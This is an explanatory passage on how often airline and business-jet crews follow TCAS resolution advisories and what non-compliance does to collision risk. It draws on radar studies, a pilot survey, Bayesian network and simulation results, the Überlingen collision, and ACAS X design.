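Londner and Moss used a Bayesian network, a diagram of how variables depend on one another. Arrows run from "parent" variables to their "children", and each child has a table of probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Once the parents are known, variables further back add nothing to the prediction. For example, suppose an aircraft's type affected compliance only because some types make more parallel approaches. Its type would no longer matter once the model included whether the aircraft was on a parallel approach.

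The network has 14 variables. Nine describe the situation when the advisory came:

- the category of aircraft
- the class of airspace
- the TCAS sensitivity level, which rises with altitude
- whether the other aircraft was transmitting the general code for visual flight
- whether the aircraft were approaching parallel runways
- the angle between their courses
- the difference in their altitudes
- the horizontal distance between them
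- the vertical speed of the aircraft that received the advisory

Two more record whether the advisory was Climb or Descend and whether it required a rate reversal. A rate reversal here means the aircraft was climbing or descending at more than 400 feet per minute when TCAS issued an advisory in the opposite direction. The last three are the crew's response and the vertical and horizontal distances between the aircraft as they passed.

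Software then worked out the arrows by trying different arrangements and scoring how well each represented the encounters, a process called structure learning. Londner and Moss ruled out arrows that ran backwards in time, so the distance at which two aircraft passed could not be a cause of the crew's response. They compared six candidate networks and chose the one with the second-best score, which was simpler than the best because no variable could have more than five arrows pointing to it.

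In this network, five variables determine the probability that a crew complies.

| Variable | Relative influence | When crews comply less |
|---|---|---|
| Rate reversal | 0.31 | When the advisory requires one |
| Parallel approach | 0.27 | On parallel approaches |
| Climb or Descend | 0.15 | When the advisory is Climb |
| Horizontal distance | 0.14 | When the other aircraft is closer |
| Vertical speed | 0.12 | Weak relationship, possibly due to the scoring |

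The list depends partly on the choice of network. The best-scoring candidate added a sixth parent, the code for visual flight. Two candidates built with a different algorithm left out parallel approaches and the type of advisory, but fitted the data less well. Londner and Moss give influence figures for five networks. Rate reversal had the most influence in four of them and was a close second in the fifth.

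### Rate reversals and parallel approaches

The next table shows how the two strongest predictors combine. The figures for encounters without a rate reversal are calculated from the published ones.

| Encounters | Share of sample | Crews that complied |
|---|---|---|
| All with a rate reversal | 35% | 29% |
| All on parallel approaches | 32% | 45% |
| Rate reversal on a parallel approach | 16% | 7% |
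| Rate reversal elsewhere | 20% | 47% |
| No rate reversal, parallel approach | 16% | About 82% |
| No rate reversal elsewhere | 49% | About 68% |

Parallel approaches lower compliance only with Climb advisories. The published rates imply that crews on these approaches complied with about 7% of Climb advisories and 89% of Descend advisories. Climb advisories accounted for 92% of the cases on parallel approaches where the crew did not comply.

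Following a Climb advisory at that point would in effect mean a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and flies another approach. IATA says crews should go around if an advisory requires a climb when the aircraft is configured for landing. Londner and Moss still find the low compliance understandable, because go-arounds are disruptive, TCAS often alerts unnecessarily on these approaches, and pilots can often see the other aircraft.

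The scoring exaggerates the contrast between Climb and Descend, because an aircraft already descending faster than 400 feet per minute passes the American test for Descend even if the crew does nothing. The network's highest probability of compliance, 99.98%, is for such an aircraft, told to descend when it is already descending at about 500 feet per minute on a parallel approach. If the same aircraft receives Climb instead, the probability falls to 4.4%, the lowest in the network, in large part because the crew now has to act to comply.

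The same problem affects the comparison outside parallel approaches. But the 47% for rate reversals there is more informative, because an aircraft moving the wrong way cannot count as following the advisory unless its vertical speed changes direction. Rate reversals may also explain part of the difference between Climb and Descend advisories, because about half of the Climb advisories in the sample required one, compared with 12% of the Descend advisories.

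Crews also complied less often when the other aircraft was closer, even outside parallel approaches. Londner and Moss suggest that close encounters tend to happen at slow speeds and low altitudes, where pilots are more likely to see the traffic. Their sample is poorly suited to testing this because 88% of the encounters were below 10,000 feet and only 2% were above 20,000 feet. The European sample includes many more encounters at high altitude.

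### Level aircraft in the European data

Michalski and Drozdowski grouped the European advisories by whether the aircraft was climbing, descending or level when the advisory came. The table shows their Method B results at 8 seconds after the advisory.

| Aircraft's movement | Followed Climb | Followed Descend | No response to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 29 of 73 (40%) | 12 of 28 (43%) | 13 of 101 (13%) |
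| Descending | 13 of 53 (25%) | 29 of 78 (37%) | 26 of 131 (20%) |
| Level | 2 of 22 (9%) | 0 of 16 (0%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |

One paper concludes that compliance appears better when the advisory matches the aircraft's direction. This was true of Climb advisories but not of Descend advisories, which crews followed slightly more often when climbing than when descending. For both types combined, crews followed 38% of advisories that matched the aircraft's direction and 31% of those that opposed it, a difference that could be due to chance.

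The result for level aircraft is much clearer, although there were only 38. Two crews followed the advisory, and 24 showed no visible response, though some of those may have responded after the 8-second check. On radar, a planned change of vertical speed can look like a response, but a level aircraft normally stays level unless its crew acts on the advisory. These 38 cases are therefore the best test in the European data of whether crews will leave their altitude to follow a TCAS advisory.

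The published American compliance probabilities count both level aircraft and those already moving in the advised direction as having no rate reversal. Away from parallel approaches, compliance in this combined group was 68%, but it could be much lower for level aircraft alone.

### High altitude

Michalski and Drozdowski's Method A results for Climb and Descend, when combined, show no improvement in compliance with altitude. Pilots are generally thought to disregard advisories more often at low altitude, where other aircraft are easier to see because they close more slowly and pass nearer. If seeing the other aircraft were the main reason for not complying, compliance should improve with height.

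| Altitude | Advisories | Followed | Too weak | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3,000 ft | 20 | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| 3,000 to 10,000 ft | 87 | 28% | 51% | 20% |
| 10,000 to 18,000 ft | 30 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 18,000 to 29,000 ft | 65 | 23% | 68% | 6% |
| Above 29,000 ft | 68 | 16% | 74% | 3% |

Compliance was lowest above 29,000 feet, though the differences between altitude bands could be due to chance. Michalski and Drozdowski say these results contradict the usual belief. The results at least show that poor compliance also occurs at altitudes where pilots cannot easily see the traffic.

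The type of failure changes more clearly with altitude. The share of opposite responses fell from 22% below 10,000 feet to 5% above 18,000 feet, but crew behaviour may not have differed. If a crew ignores a Climb advisory, Method A counts the response as opposite when the aircraft is descending but as too weak when it is level. Method B would record no response either way, but Michalski and Drozdowski do not break down its results by altitude.

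For Level Off, crews did slightly better at high altitude, following 48% of advisories above 29,000 feet and 40% of those below 18,000.

### Airlines, business jets and aircraft types

Airline crews followed 59% of their advisories under Method B, compared with 51% for cargo operators, 41% for military and other flights, and 40% for business aircraft. The cargo and military groups had fewer than 50 advisories each, but the business group had 185.

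The gap between airline and business crews remains when they receive the same type of advisory. Airline crews followed 67% of Level Off advisories, and business crews followed 47%. For Climb and Descend, the rates were closer, at 34% and 25%, but 38% of business crews showed no response, compared with 15% of airline crews. In EUROCONTROL's study of terminal areas a decade earlier, most of the crews who did not comply were flying business jets.

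The country of registration made little difference. Crews followed 55% of advisories in aircraft registered in member countries of EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and 52% in aircraft registered elsewhere.

There was also no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing. Among the larger groups, Embraer regional jet crews followed the highest share of advisories, at 72%, compared with 61% for the Airbus A320 family. But only 14% of the Embraers' advisories were Climb or Descend, half the A320 family's share. For Level Off advisories alone, the two groups' rates were almost equal, at 76% and 73%.

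Crews of Cessna business jets had a lower rate, following 30% of 57 advisories. Their rate was low for Level Off as well as for Climb and Descend. Crews of Beechcraft turboprops had the lowest rate, 21%, but they received only 14 advisories and followed 3. Most of the 14 were Climb or Descend. Michalski and Drozdowski warn that these groups are too small to show whether there is a systemic problem.

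### Advisories between separated aircraft

Crews might disregard TCAS partly because it often issues advisories when nothing has gone wrong. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) classified the advisories that the FAA's radar network recorded around large American airports.

| Situation | Share of advisories |
|---|---|
| Visual separation of 500 ft vertically | 51% |
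| Airport traffic pattern | 15% |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 12% |
| Controlled separation of 1,000 ft vertically | 6% |
| Other | 16% |

More than 80% of the advisories occurred during normal operations, mostly when aircraft flying under instrument rules and aircraft flying under visual rules were 500 feet apart. Holland and colleagues note that such visual separation is rare outside the United States.

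A crew that ignored every advisory issued in the United States would therefore usually find that the other aircraft passed safely. This misleads pilots, because a safe outcome seems to confirm that they were right to ignore TCAS, even if they had no good way of knowing that at the time.

The 80% includes the milder advisories, which TCAS often issues in routine encounters and many of which require no manoeuvre. It therefore does not mean that crews were right to disregard 80% of Climb and Descend advisories.

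### The reasons pilots gave

Radar does not show why a crew did not follow an advisory, so EUROCONTROL asked pilots. Existing estimates of how often crews did not follow advisories ranged from 1% to 35%. The 1% estimate came from a keyword search of European reports, which would miss any case not described with those keywords.

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) describes the anonymous online survey of 3,800 pilots from at least 90 countries. Of these, 1,387 had received a resolution advisory in the previous five years. Among the 1,321 who answered the next questions, 194 (15%) said their crew could not follow, or did not follow precisely, at least one advisory. EUROCONTROL estimated from the answers that crews had not followed about 11% of advisories.

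That is far below the 45% from European radar under Method B. Some pilots may have been unwilling to report a mistake, and others may not have known they had made one. A pilot who climbs at 1,000 feet per minute instead of 1,500 may remember following the advisory, but radar would record a weak response. The survey also found that the type of advisory made no difference, whereas European radar showed crews following Level Off twice as often as Climb and Descend. Weak responses account for much of that gap, and pilots may not have noticed them.

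The survey is more useful for the reasons pilots gave, which 131 of them reported.

| Main reason for not following | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Saw or visually avoided the traffic | 59 (45%) |
| Advisory ended before they could respond | 20 (15%) |
| Too close to the ground | 14 (11%) |
| Did not trust TCAS | 6 (5%) |
| Parallel approach or closely spaced runways | 6 (5%) |
| Contradictory instruction from the controller | 5 (4%) |
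| Heard that the other pilot was responding | 4 (3%) |
| Late or incorrect response by the pilot flying | 3 (2%) |
| Other | 14 (11%) |

EUROCONTROL considers that 38% of these cases may have been legitimate. This is generous, because it includes the six pilots who did not trust TCAS and the six who cited parallel or closely spaced runways. ICAO allows a crew to disregard an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and neither reason meets that condition. Only 14% of the reasons clearly meet it. These were closeness to the ground, other cockpit warnings and the limits of the aircraft's performance. The FAA also lets pilots rely on sight under certain conditions, and if every pilot who saw the traffic met them, the share would rise to 59%. The true share under the FAA's rule must be lower, because some of those pilots will have misjudged the other aircraft's path or watched the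 wrong one.

Seeing the other aircraft mattered most near the ground. Of the advisories that pilots said they had not followed, 46% came below 3,000 feet, compared with 13% of those they said they had followed. Pilots gave seeing the other aircraft as their reason for not following 32 times below 3,000 feet and 6 times above 20,000 feet, where they said equally often that the advisory had been too short.

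This seems to conflict with the radar data, in which compliance did not improve with altitude. A likely explanation is that pilots remember deciding not to follow an advisory, and make that decision mostly at low altitude, while the radar figures for noncompliance also include slow and gentle responses that pilots do not think of as failures.

Training may also affect whether pilots follow an advisory. Among pilots who had not followed one, 58% said their simulator instructors warned them that an exercise would include an advisory, compared with 46% of those who had followed theirs. This does not prove that surprise exercises improve responses, because airlines that use them may also train their crews better in other ways.

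### Judgement or error

Pilots can have good reasons not to follow an advisory. In one of EUROCONTROL's examples, a regional jet had abandoned its landing and levelled off at 1,800 feet when an Airbus A320 that had just taken off climbed towards it. The jet's advisory was to descend and the A320's was to climb. The jet's pilot could see the A320 and thought descending so close to the ground was the greater risk. The pilot instead turned right and passed half a nautical mile behind the A320. This decision is defensible even under ICAO's rule, because the pilot was concerned about the aircraft's safety.

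In another example, a business jet on a visual approach received a Climb advisory because of a small Cessna. The crew could see the Cessna and kept descending, but did not realise that it was descending too. The aircraft passed 0.2 nautical miles apart at the same altitude. If the crew had followed the advisory, the two aircraft would have passed more than 250 feet apart vertically.

Holland and colleagues say that pilots are generally reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them or descend towards one below. One Boeing 777 crew did not follow a Descend advisory that would have taken it through the altitude of a Cessna Citation climbing from below. On the traffic display, descending seemed to bring the two aircraft closer together, and the captain thought descending was dangerous. The crew then ignored an Increase Descent advisory, and the aircraft passed half a nautical mile apart horizontally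 and 100 to 200 feet apart vertically.

All three crews made a deliberate choice, and two of them chose badly. A pilot's belief that the other aircraft will miss explains why the pilot ignored TCAS, but does not justify ignoring it. The case for trusting the pilot is strongest on a parallel approach in clear weather, where the other aircraft is expected to be nearby and an unnecessary go-around causes real disruption. It is much weaker in cruise, where pilots are less able to judge the other aircraft's path by eye and following the advisory causes little disruption.

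Deliberate refusal also cannot easily explain most of the poor European responses. Under Method B, 176 crews fell short of what a Climb or Descend advisory required, but 104 of them changed their vertical speed in the right direction by too little. Most of these 104 crews probably accepted the advisory and carried it out poorly. Some may have chosen to make only a small correction because they could see the traffic, and others may have been levelling off anyway. The remaining 72 showed no response or moved the wrong way, and refusals are most likely among these crews.

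Radar data don't show whether a pilot chose not to follow an advisory or made a mistake. A pilot watching the right aircraft, one watching the wrong aircraft and one who missed the announcement can all fly the same path. The network can predict that a crew on a parallel approach will probably not climb, but it also can't determine whether that is because the pilots can see the traffic, want to land or expect a false alarm.

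Weather records could help test whether pilots disregard advisories because they can see the other aircraft. Pilots in cloud cannot rely on sight, so if compliance on the same approaches were no better in cloud than in clear weather, sight would be a poor explanation. The stored American recordings cannot be matched to weather records, because Lincoln Laboratory removes the day of the month from them. Michalski and Drozdowski did not study crews' reasons and recommend separate research on them.

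Interviews can explain why some crews did not follow an advisory, but not others. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* describes a 2011 incident over Switzerland in which the crew of a small business jet received a Climb advisory but followed a controller's clearance to descend. The jet passed 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally from an Airbus A319, and neither crew saw the other aircraft. Both of the jet's pilots were experienced managers at their company, whose procedures required them to follow the advisory. The investigators could not explain why the pilots had descended.

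## What the measured responses do to collision risk

In the European radar data, aircraft whose crews followed a Climb or Descend advisory passed farther from the other traffic than aircraft whose crews did not. Michalski and Drozdowski measured this by vertical miss distance, the difference in altitude when two aircraft are closest. They included only encounters in which the aircraft passed within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. They excluded excessive responses, and they also excluded aircraft that received more than one advisory because a later advisory could have changed the outcome.

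The table gives the average vertical miss distance by Method A, with the number of cases in brackets.

| Advisory | Followed | Too weak | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 643 ft (1) | 331 ft (11) | 268 ft (8) |
| Descend | 407 ft (4) | 295 ft (12) | 60 ft (2) |
| Level Off, upward sense | 688 ft (17) | 565 ft (3) | 637 ft (13) |
| Level Off, downward sense | 615 ft (6) | 836 ft (3) | 872 ft (7) |

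The Climb figures compare a single crew with 19 others, and the results within each group vary widely. Of the aircraft whose crews responded too weakly to a Climb advisory, one passed 24 feet vertically from the other aircraft and another passed 858 feet away. Method B gives the same pattern. For Climb and Descend together, the average vertical separation was about 460 feet for the 7 crews who followed the advisory, 280 feet for the 26 who showed no response and 100 feet for the 2 who moved the wrong way.

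Londner and Moss found a similar relationship in a much larger American sample of about 55,000 encounters, none involving parallel approaches. Crews who complied passed with more vertical separation, but their horizontal separation was no different. This is what one would expect if the vertical manoeuvre caused the extra separation.

Most of the "opposite" responses to downward Level Off advisories in the European data were late level-offs, which could still leave nearly the full 1,000 feet planned between the aircraft. The closest point can also come long after the advisory, when the miss distance depends on the aircraft's clearance and hardly at all on the crew's response. This may explain why the European averages seem to show that crews did better by disobeying these advisories.

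None of these averages can be converted into a collision rate. Michalski and Drozdowski point out that this would require an estimate of how close the aircraft would have come without TCAS. If a crew climbs and passes 300 feet above another aircraft, the climb may have prevented a collision or made almost no difference. In the American data, many crews who did not comply passed about 500 or 1,000 feet above or below the other aircraft, which are normal separations.

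The selection of European cases also removed many good responses. It excluded crews that gained more than 1,000 feet of separation and crews whose Climb advisory TCAS weakened to Level Off because the climb had worked. Of the 33 crews who followed a Climb advisory by Method A, only one remains in the table.

### Risk ratios

Researchers estimate what would have happened without TCAS by simulating each encounter with and without it. The encounters come from a statistical model of how aircraft approach each other, built from radar recordings. Researchers then count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1*, a study for EUROCONTROL by Chabert and Drévillon (2008), counts one actual collision for every ten near mid-air collisions.

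The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 0.02 means TCAS prevents 98% of near mid-air collisions, and a ratio above 1 means TCAS makes them more likely.

Espindle and colleagues calculated risk ratios from 500,000 encounters based on American traffic and compared them with earlier results based on European traffic. In the figures below, which are for version 7.1, crews who respond do so with the standard delay and acceleration.

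| Encounter | American model | European model |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both crews respond | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Both aircraft have TCAS and one crew does not respond | 0.096 | 0.202 |
| The other aircraft does not have TCAS | 0.123 | 0.221 |

When one crew ignores its advisory, the risk is six times as high in the American model and ten times as high in the European one. The crew that responds is then only slightly safer than if the other aircraft had no TCAS.

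TCAS itself causes some of the added risk. In the American model, the ratio is 0.096 when one crew does not respond, and 0.043 of that comes from near mid-air collisions that would not have happened without TCAS, because the manoeuvre brings the two aircraft together. When both crews respond, such cases contribute only 0.003.

The American risk ratios are lower partly because more of the aircraft are flying level, which makes their paths easier to predict. But the American data include seven times as many encounters per flight hour. With one crew not responding, the models imply about 4.9 near mid-air collisions per million flight hours in the United States and 1.3 in Europe, even though the American risk ratio is less than half the European one.

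These ratios also allow a rough estimate of what the measured response rates cost. Suppose each crew either responds exactly as TCAS assumes or does nothing, and that one crew's choice does not affect the other's. If a share p of crews respond, the risk ratio between two aircraft with TCAS is

p² × R₂ + 2p(1 − p) × R₁ + (1 − p)²

where R₂ is the ratio when both crews respond and R₁ the ratio when only one does. The last term covers encounters in which neither responds, where TCAS has no effect and the ratio is 1.

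| Crews who respond | Both have TCAS, American model | Both have TCAS, European model | Other has no TCAS, American model | Other has no TCAS, European model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Chabert and Drévillon use a response rate of 80% for European crews, which gives about six times the risk of a perfect response when both aircraft have TCAS. Encounters in which neither crew responds make up only 4% of the total but account for a third of the remaining risk. The 60% row is close to the American compliance rate for Climb and Descend advisories outside parallel approaches.

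The estimate overstates the risk from crews who respond weakly, because it treats them as doing nothing, and understates the risk from crews who move the wrong way. Two crews' choices may also be linked, for example when each sees the other aircraft in clear weather and decides not to manoeuvre.

### Überlingen and the failure to reverse

In the Überlingen collision, the cargo crew followed its TCAS advisory to descend. The Russian crew received an advisory to climb but followed the controller's instruction to descend. Kuchar and Drumm report that both advisories came before the controller had finished speaking. TCAS then strengthened both advisories, but the Russian crew kept descending, and the aircraft collided about 35 seconds after the first advisories.

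Reversing both advisories could have prevented the collision, because the Russian crew was already descending and the cargo crew was following its TCAS advisories. Only the aircraft with the lower Mode S address could start a reversal, and that was the Russian one. Version 7.0 did not reverse the advisories because it projected the Russian aircraft's path as if the crew were following the climb advisory, and until the last few seconds that projected climb gave enough separation.

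The aircraft would probably have collided even if the cargo aircraft had had the lower address. Version 7.0 did not allow a reversal while two aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically, and these two stayed that close throughout.

Version 7.1 removes both obstacles. It checks whether the aircraft is moving as the advisory requires and, if not, projects its actual vertical speed instead. It can also reverse an advisory when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. Kuchar and Drumm report simulations of encounters in which one crew did not follow its advisory. Where the new logic changed the outcome, it increased separation in 92% of cases. It prevented a near mid-air collision in 22% and caused one in 2%.

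Across all the European simulations in which one crew did not respond, version 7.1 lowered the risk ratio from 0.231 to 0.202. The improvement is worthwhile, but the ratio would fall to 0.02 if both crews responded.

Chabert and Drévillon estimate that version 7.0's failure to reverse advisories would cause a collision in Europe about once every 4 years. The estimate depends on the rate of these failures, which they derived from only two events in one airline's records.

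Chabert and Drévillon made a similar estimate for crews who increased their vertical speed after "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". French records for 2004 and 2005 contained 15 such events in which an aircraft overshot its altitude, in 3.93 million flight hours. From the miss distances, they calculated that about one such event in 700 would end in a collision, or one collision every 15 years across Europe. They expected version 7.1 to reduce the combined risk of these two problems from one collision every 3 years to one every 12.

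### Why an average response rate understates the risk

The estimate above for different response rates gives every crew the same chance of responding. Londner and Moss tested the effect of that assumption by simulating 3,976,080 encounters with four models of the pilot. They simulated each encounter with TCAS on both aircraft, and again with TCAS on one and only a Mode S transponder on the other.

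| Pilot model | Chance of responding when the first corrective advisory is Climb or Descend | Chance of responding in other encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect response | 100% | 100% |
| One average for all encounters | 86% | 86% |
| Average for Climb and Descend | 66% | 100% |
| Specific to the encounter | Calculated from their Bayesian network | 100% |

Collision risk rose with each response model, from the perfect response to the encounter-specific one. A chart shows the risk ratios without listing their values.

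The last step is the most informative because the two models have the same average response rate and differ only in which crews respond. Londner and Moss found that crews were less likely to respond in the encounters where responding would help most, so the average rate overstates how often crews respond in those encounters.

Suppose there are two kinds of encounter, each of which would produce 100 near mid-air collisions without TCAS. In the first kind, 80 would be prevented if every crew responded, but only half do, so 40 are prevented. In the second, only 20 would be prevented if every crew responded, and 80% do, so 16 are prevented. That leaves 144 near mid-air collisions. If the response rate were the average of 65% in both kinds, responses would appear to prevent 52 and 13, leaving 135.

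The 86% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. It is meant to be a weighted average of 66% and 100%, but Londner and Moss say the 66% applied to only about 20% of encounters, which would give 93%. The discrepancy does not undermine their conclusion, because a higher response rate would have lowered the risk under the second model and widened the gap between that risk and the risks under the other two.

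The simulation tests only the effect of not responding, because simulated crews that respond always do so exactly on time and at the standard acceleration. A crew that climbed at 500 feet per minute counts as compliant in the radar data, but in the simulation it climbs at 1,500. The models also assume that every crew responds to Level Off, except for the one that applies an 86% response rate throughout. Even the encounter-specific model therefore probably overestimates how well pilots respond in these respects.

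The estimate of collision risk could be too pessimistic because the response rates come from recorded encounters that were mostly safe, while the simulated encounters are often dangerous. Crews may respond more often when the danger is real, but the radar data contain too few such cases to show whether they do.

Londner and Moss also suggest that designers consider which advisories crews are likely to follow. If a standard pilot model shows that a descent is slightly safer than a climb, TCAS will command the descent. But if crews are more likely to follow the climb in that situation, commanding the climb may prevent more collisions.

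### Late and weak responses

The most direct simulations of delay concern the Global Hawk, a large unmanned military aircraft flown from the ground over a radio link. Kuchar (2006) tested delays of 0 to 20 seconds between the advisory and the start of the manoeuvre. TCAS provided a significant benefit when the delay was under 10 seconds, but the benefit fell rapidly beyond that. In a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Billingsley found risk ratios between 0.003 and 0.079 when the Global Hawk responded in the standard way. When the delay exceeded about 15 seconds, the aircraft was less safe with TCAS than with a transponder alone.

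Kuchar and Drumm add that delay raised the risk most at low altitude and that a response out of phase with a reversed advisory could cause a collision.

These limits do not apply directly to airliners, which perform differently and have pilots on board who may see the other aircraft. But some crews in the European radar data had not responded to Climb or Descend advisories after 12 seconds.

EUROCONTROL's safety studies use a more realistic pilot model, based on three years of flight-recorder data from several European airlines. Chabert and Drévillon write that the model groups responses by delay (3, 5, 7 and 8 seconds), acceleration (0.09 to 0.3 g) and vertical speed (730 to 3,900 feet per minute), and that one in five pilots does not respond at all.

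The range matters because a late start and a gentle climb both reduce the height gained. For example, a level aircraft that follows a standard response to a Climb advisory gains about 460 feet in 25 seconds. If the pilot waits 8 seconds and then accelerates at 0.09 g to only 730 feet per minute, the aircraft gains about 180 feet. Chabert and Drévillon used the model to compare timetables for introducing version 7.1. The resulting collision rates therefore combine the effects of late, weak and absent responses and do not show how much each contributes.

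In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve, working at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, randomly varied the simulated pilot's delay and acceleration. Both match the standard model on average, with standard deviations of 1.5 seconds for the delay and 0.04 g for the acceleration.

Stroeve simulated 200,000 encounters between two equipped aircraft that would have come dangerously close without a manoeuvre. Some versions of the pilot model allowed for pilots not responding. Pilot performance was typically the largest source of near mid-air collisions, ahead of encounter geometry and sensor errors, but its contribution depended heavily on the pilot model.

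### Uncertain responses in ACAS X

ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS, uses logic computed to account for uncertainty about how pilots will respond. European rules already accept the airliner version, ACAS Xa, but Stroeve describes TCAS version 7.1 as the system now in commercial use.

Engineers designing ACAS X use a probabilistic model of how the aircraft will move and how the pilot will respond, whereas TCAS projects a single fixed response. They assign a penalty to each undesirable outcome, with a high penalty for a near mid-air collision and lower ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A computer then works out which advisory has the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stores the results in a table. In flight, ACAS X estimates the positions and speeds of the aircraft every second and looks up the advisory. Holland and colleagues describe this method,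 known as a Markov decision process.

One simple way to represent an uncertain delay is to assume that a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of starting in each second. If that chance is one in five, the average delay is 5 seconds, but about a third of pilots have still not started after 5 seconds and 11% have not started after 10. An advisory that works only with a prompt response then has a high expected penalty, even if it would work well for a pilot with the average delay. The computation may therefore select an earlier advisory, or one that leaves more room for delay.

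Holland and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS using encounters from the American model and found a risk ratio of 0.015 for ACAS X and 0.036 for TCAS. ACAS X also issued 28% fewer advisories to climb or descend and less than half as many reversals. Issuing fewer Climb and Descend advisories could help in practice, because crews follow them less often than Level Off advisories. But the evaluation used standard pilot responses, so it did not measure how much safer ACAS X is when crews respond late or not at all.

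In Stroeve's simulations with standard pilot responses, ACAS Xa was considerably better than TCAS in encounters where aircraft changed their vertical speed. But differences in how pilots responded affected the simulated collision risk much more than the choice between the two systems.

When only one crew responds, the outcome can depend on small errors in the sensor data. In one of Stroeve's examples, both aircraft were descending and only one crew followed its advisories. Without sensor errors, ACAS Xa first issued that crew an advisory to maintain its descent, then reversed it to a climb, and the aircraft passed 1,376 feet apart vertically. In a run with small sensor errors, ACAS Xa issued an advisory to increase the descent instead, and the result was a near mid-air collision.

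A slow response can even be worse than none. In another encounter between two descending aircraft with ACAS Xa, standard responses from both crews left 659 feet of vertical separation. When the second crew did nothing, ACAS Xa reversed the first crew's advisory to a climb, and the aircraft passed 450 feet apart. When the second crew responded slowly, their aircraft had only just begun to level off before ACAS Xa issued an advisory to descend again. By then the first aircraft was climbing on its reversed advisory, and the two came within the limits of a near mid-air collision.
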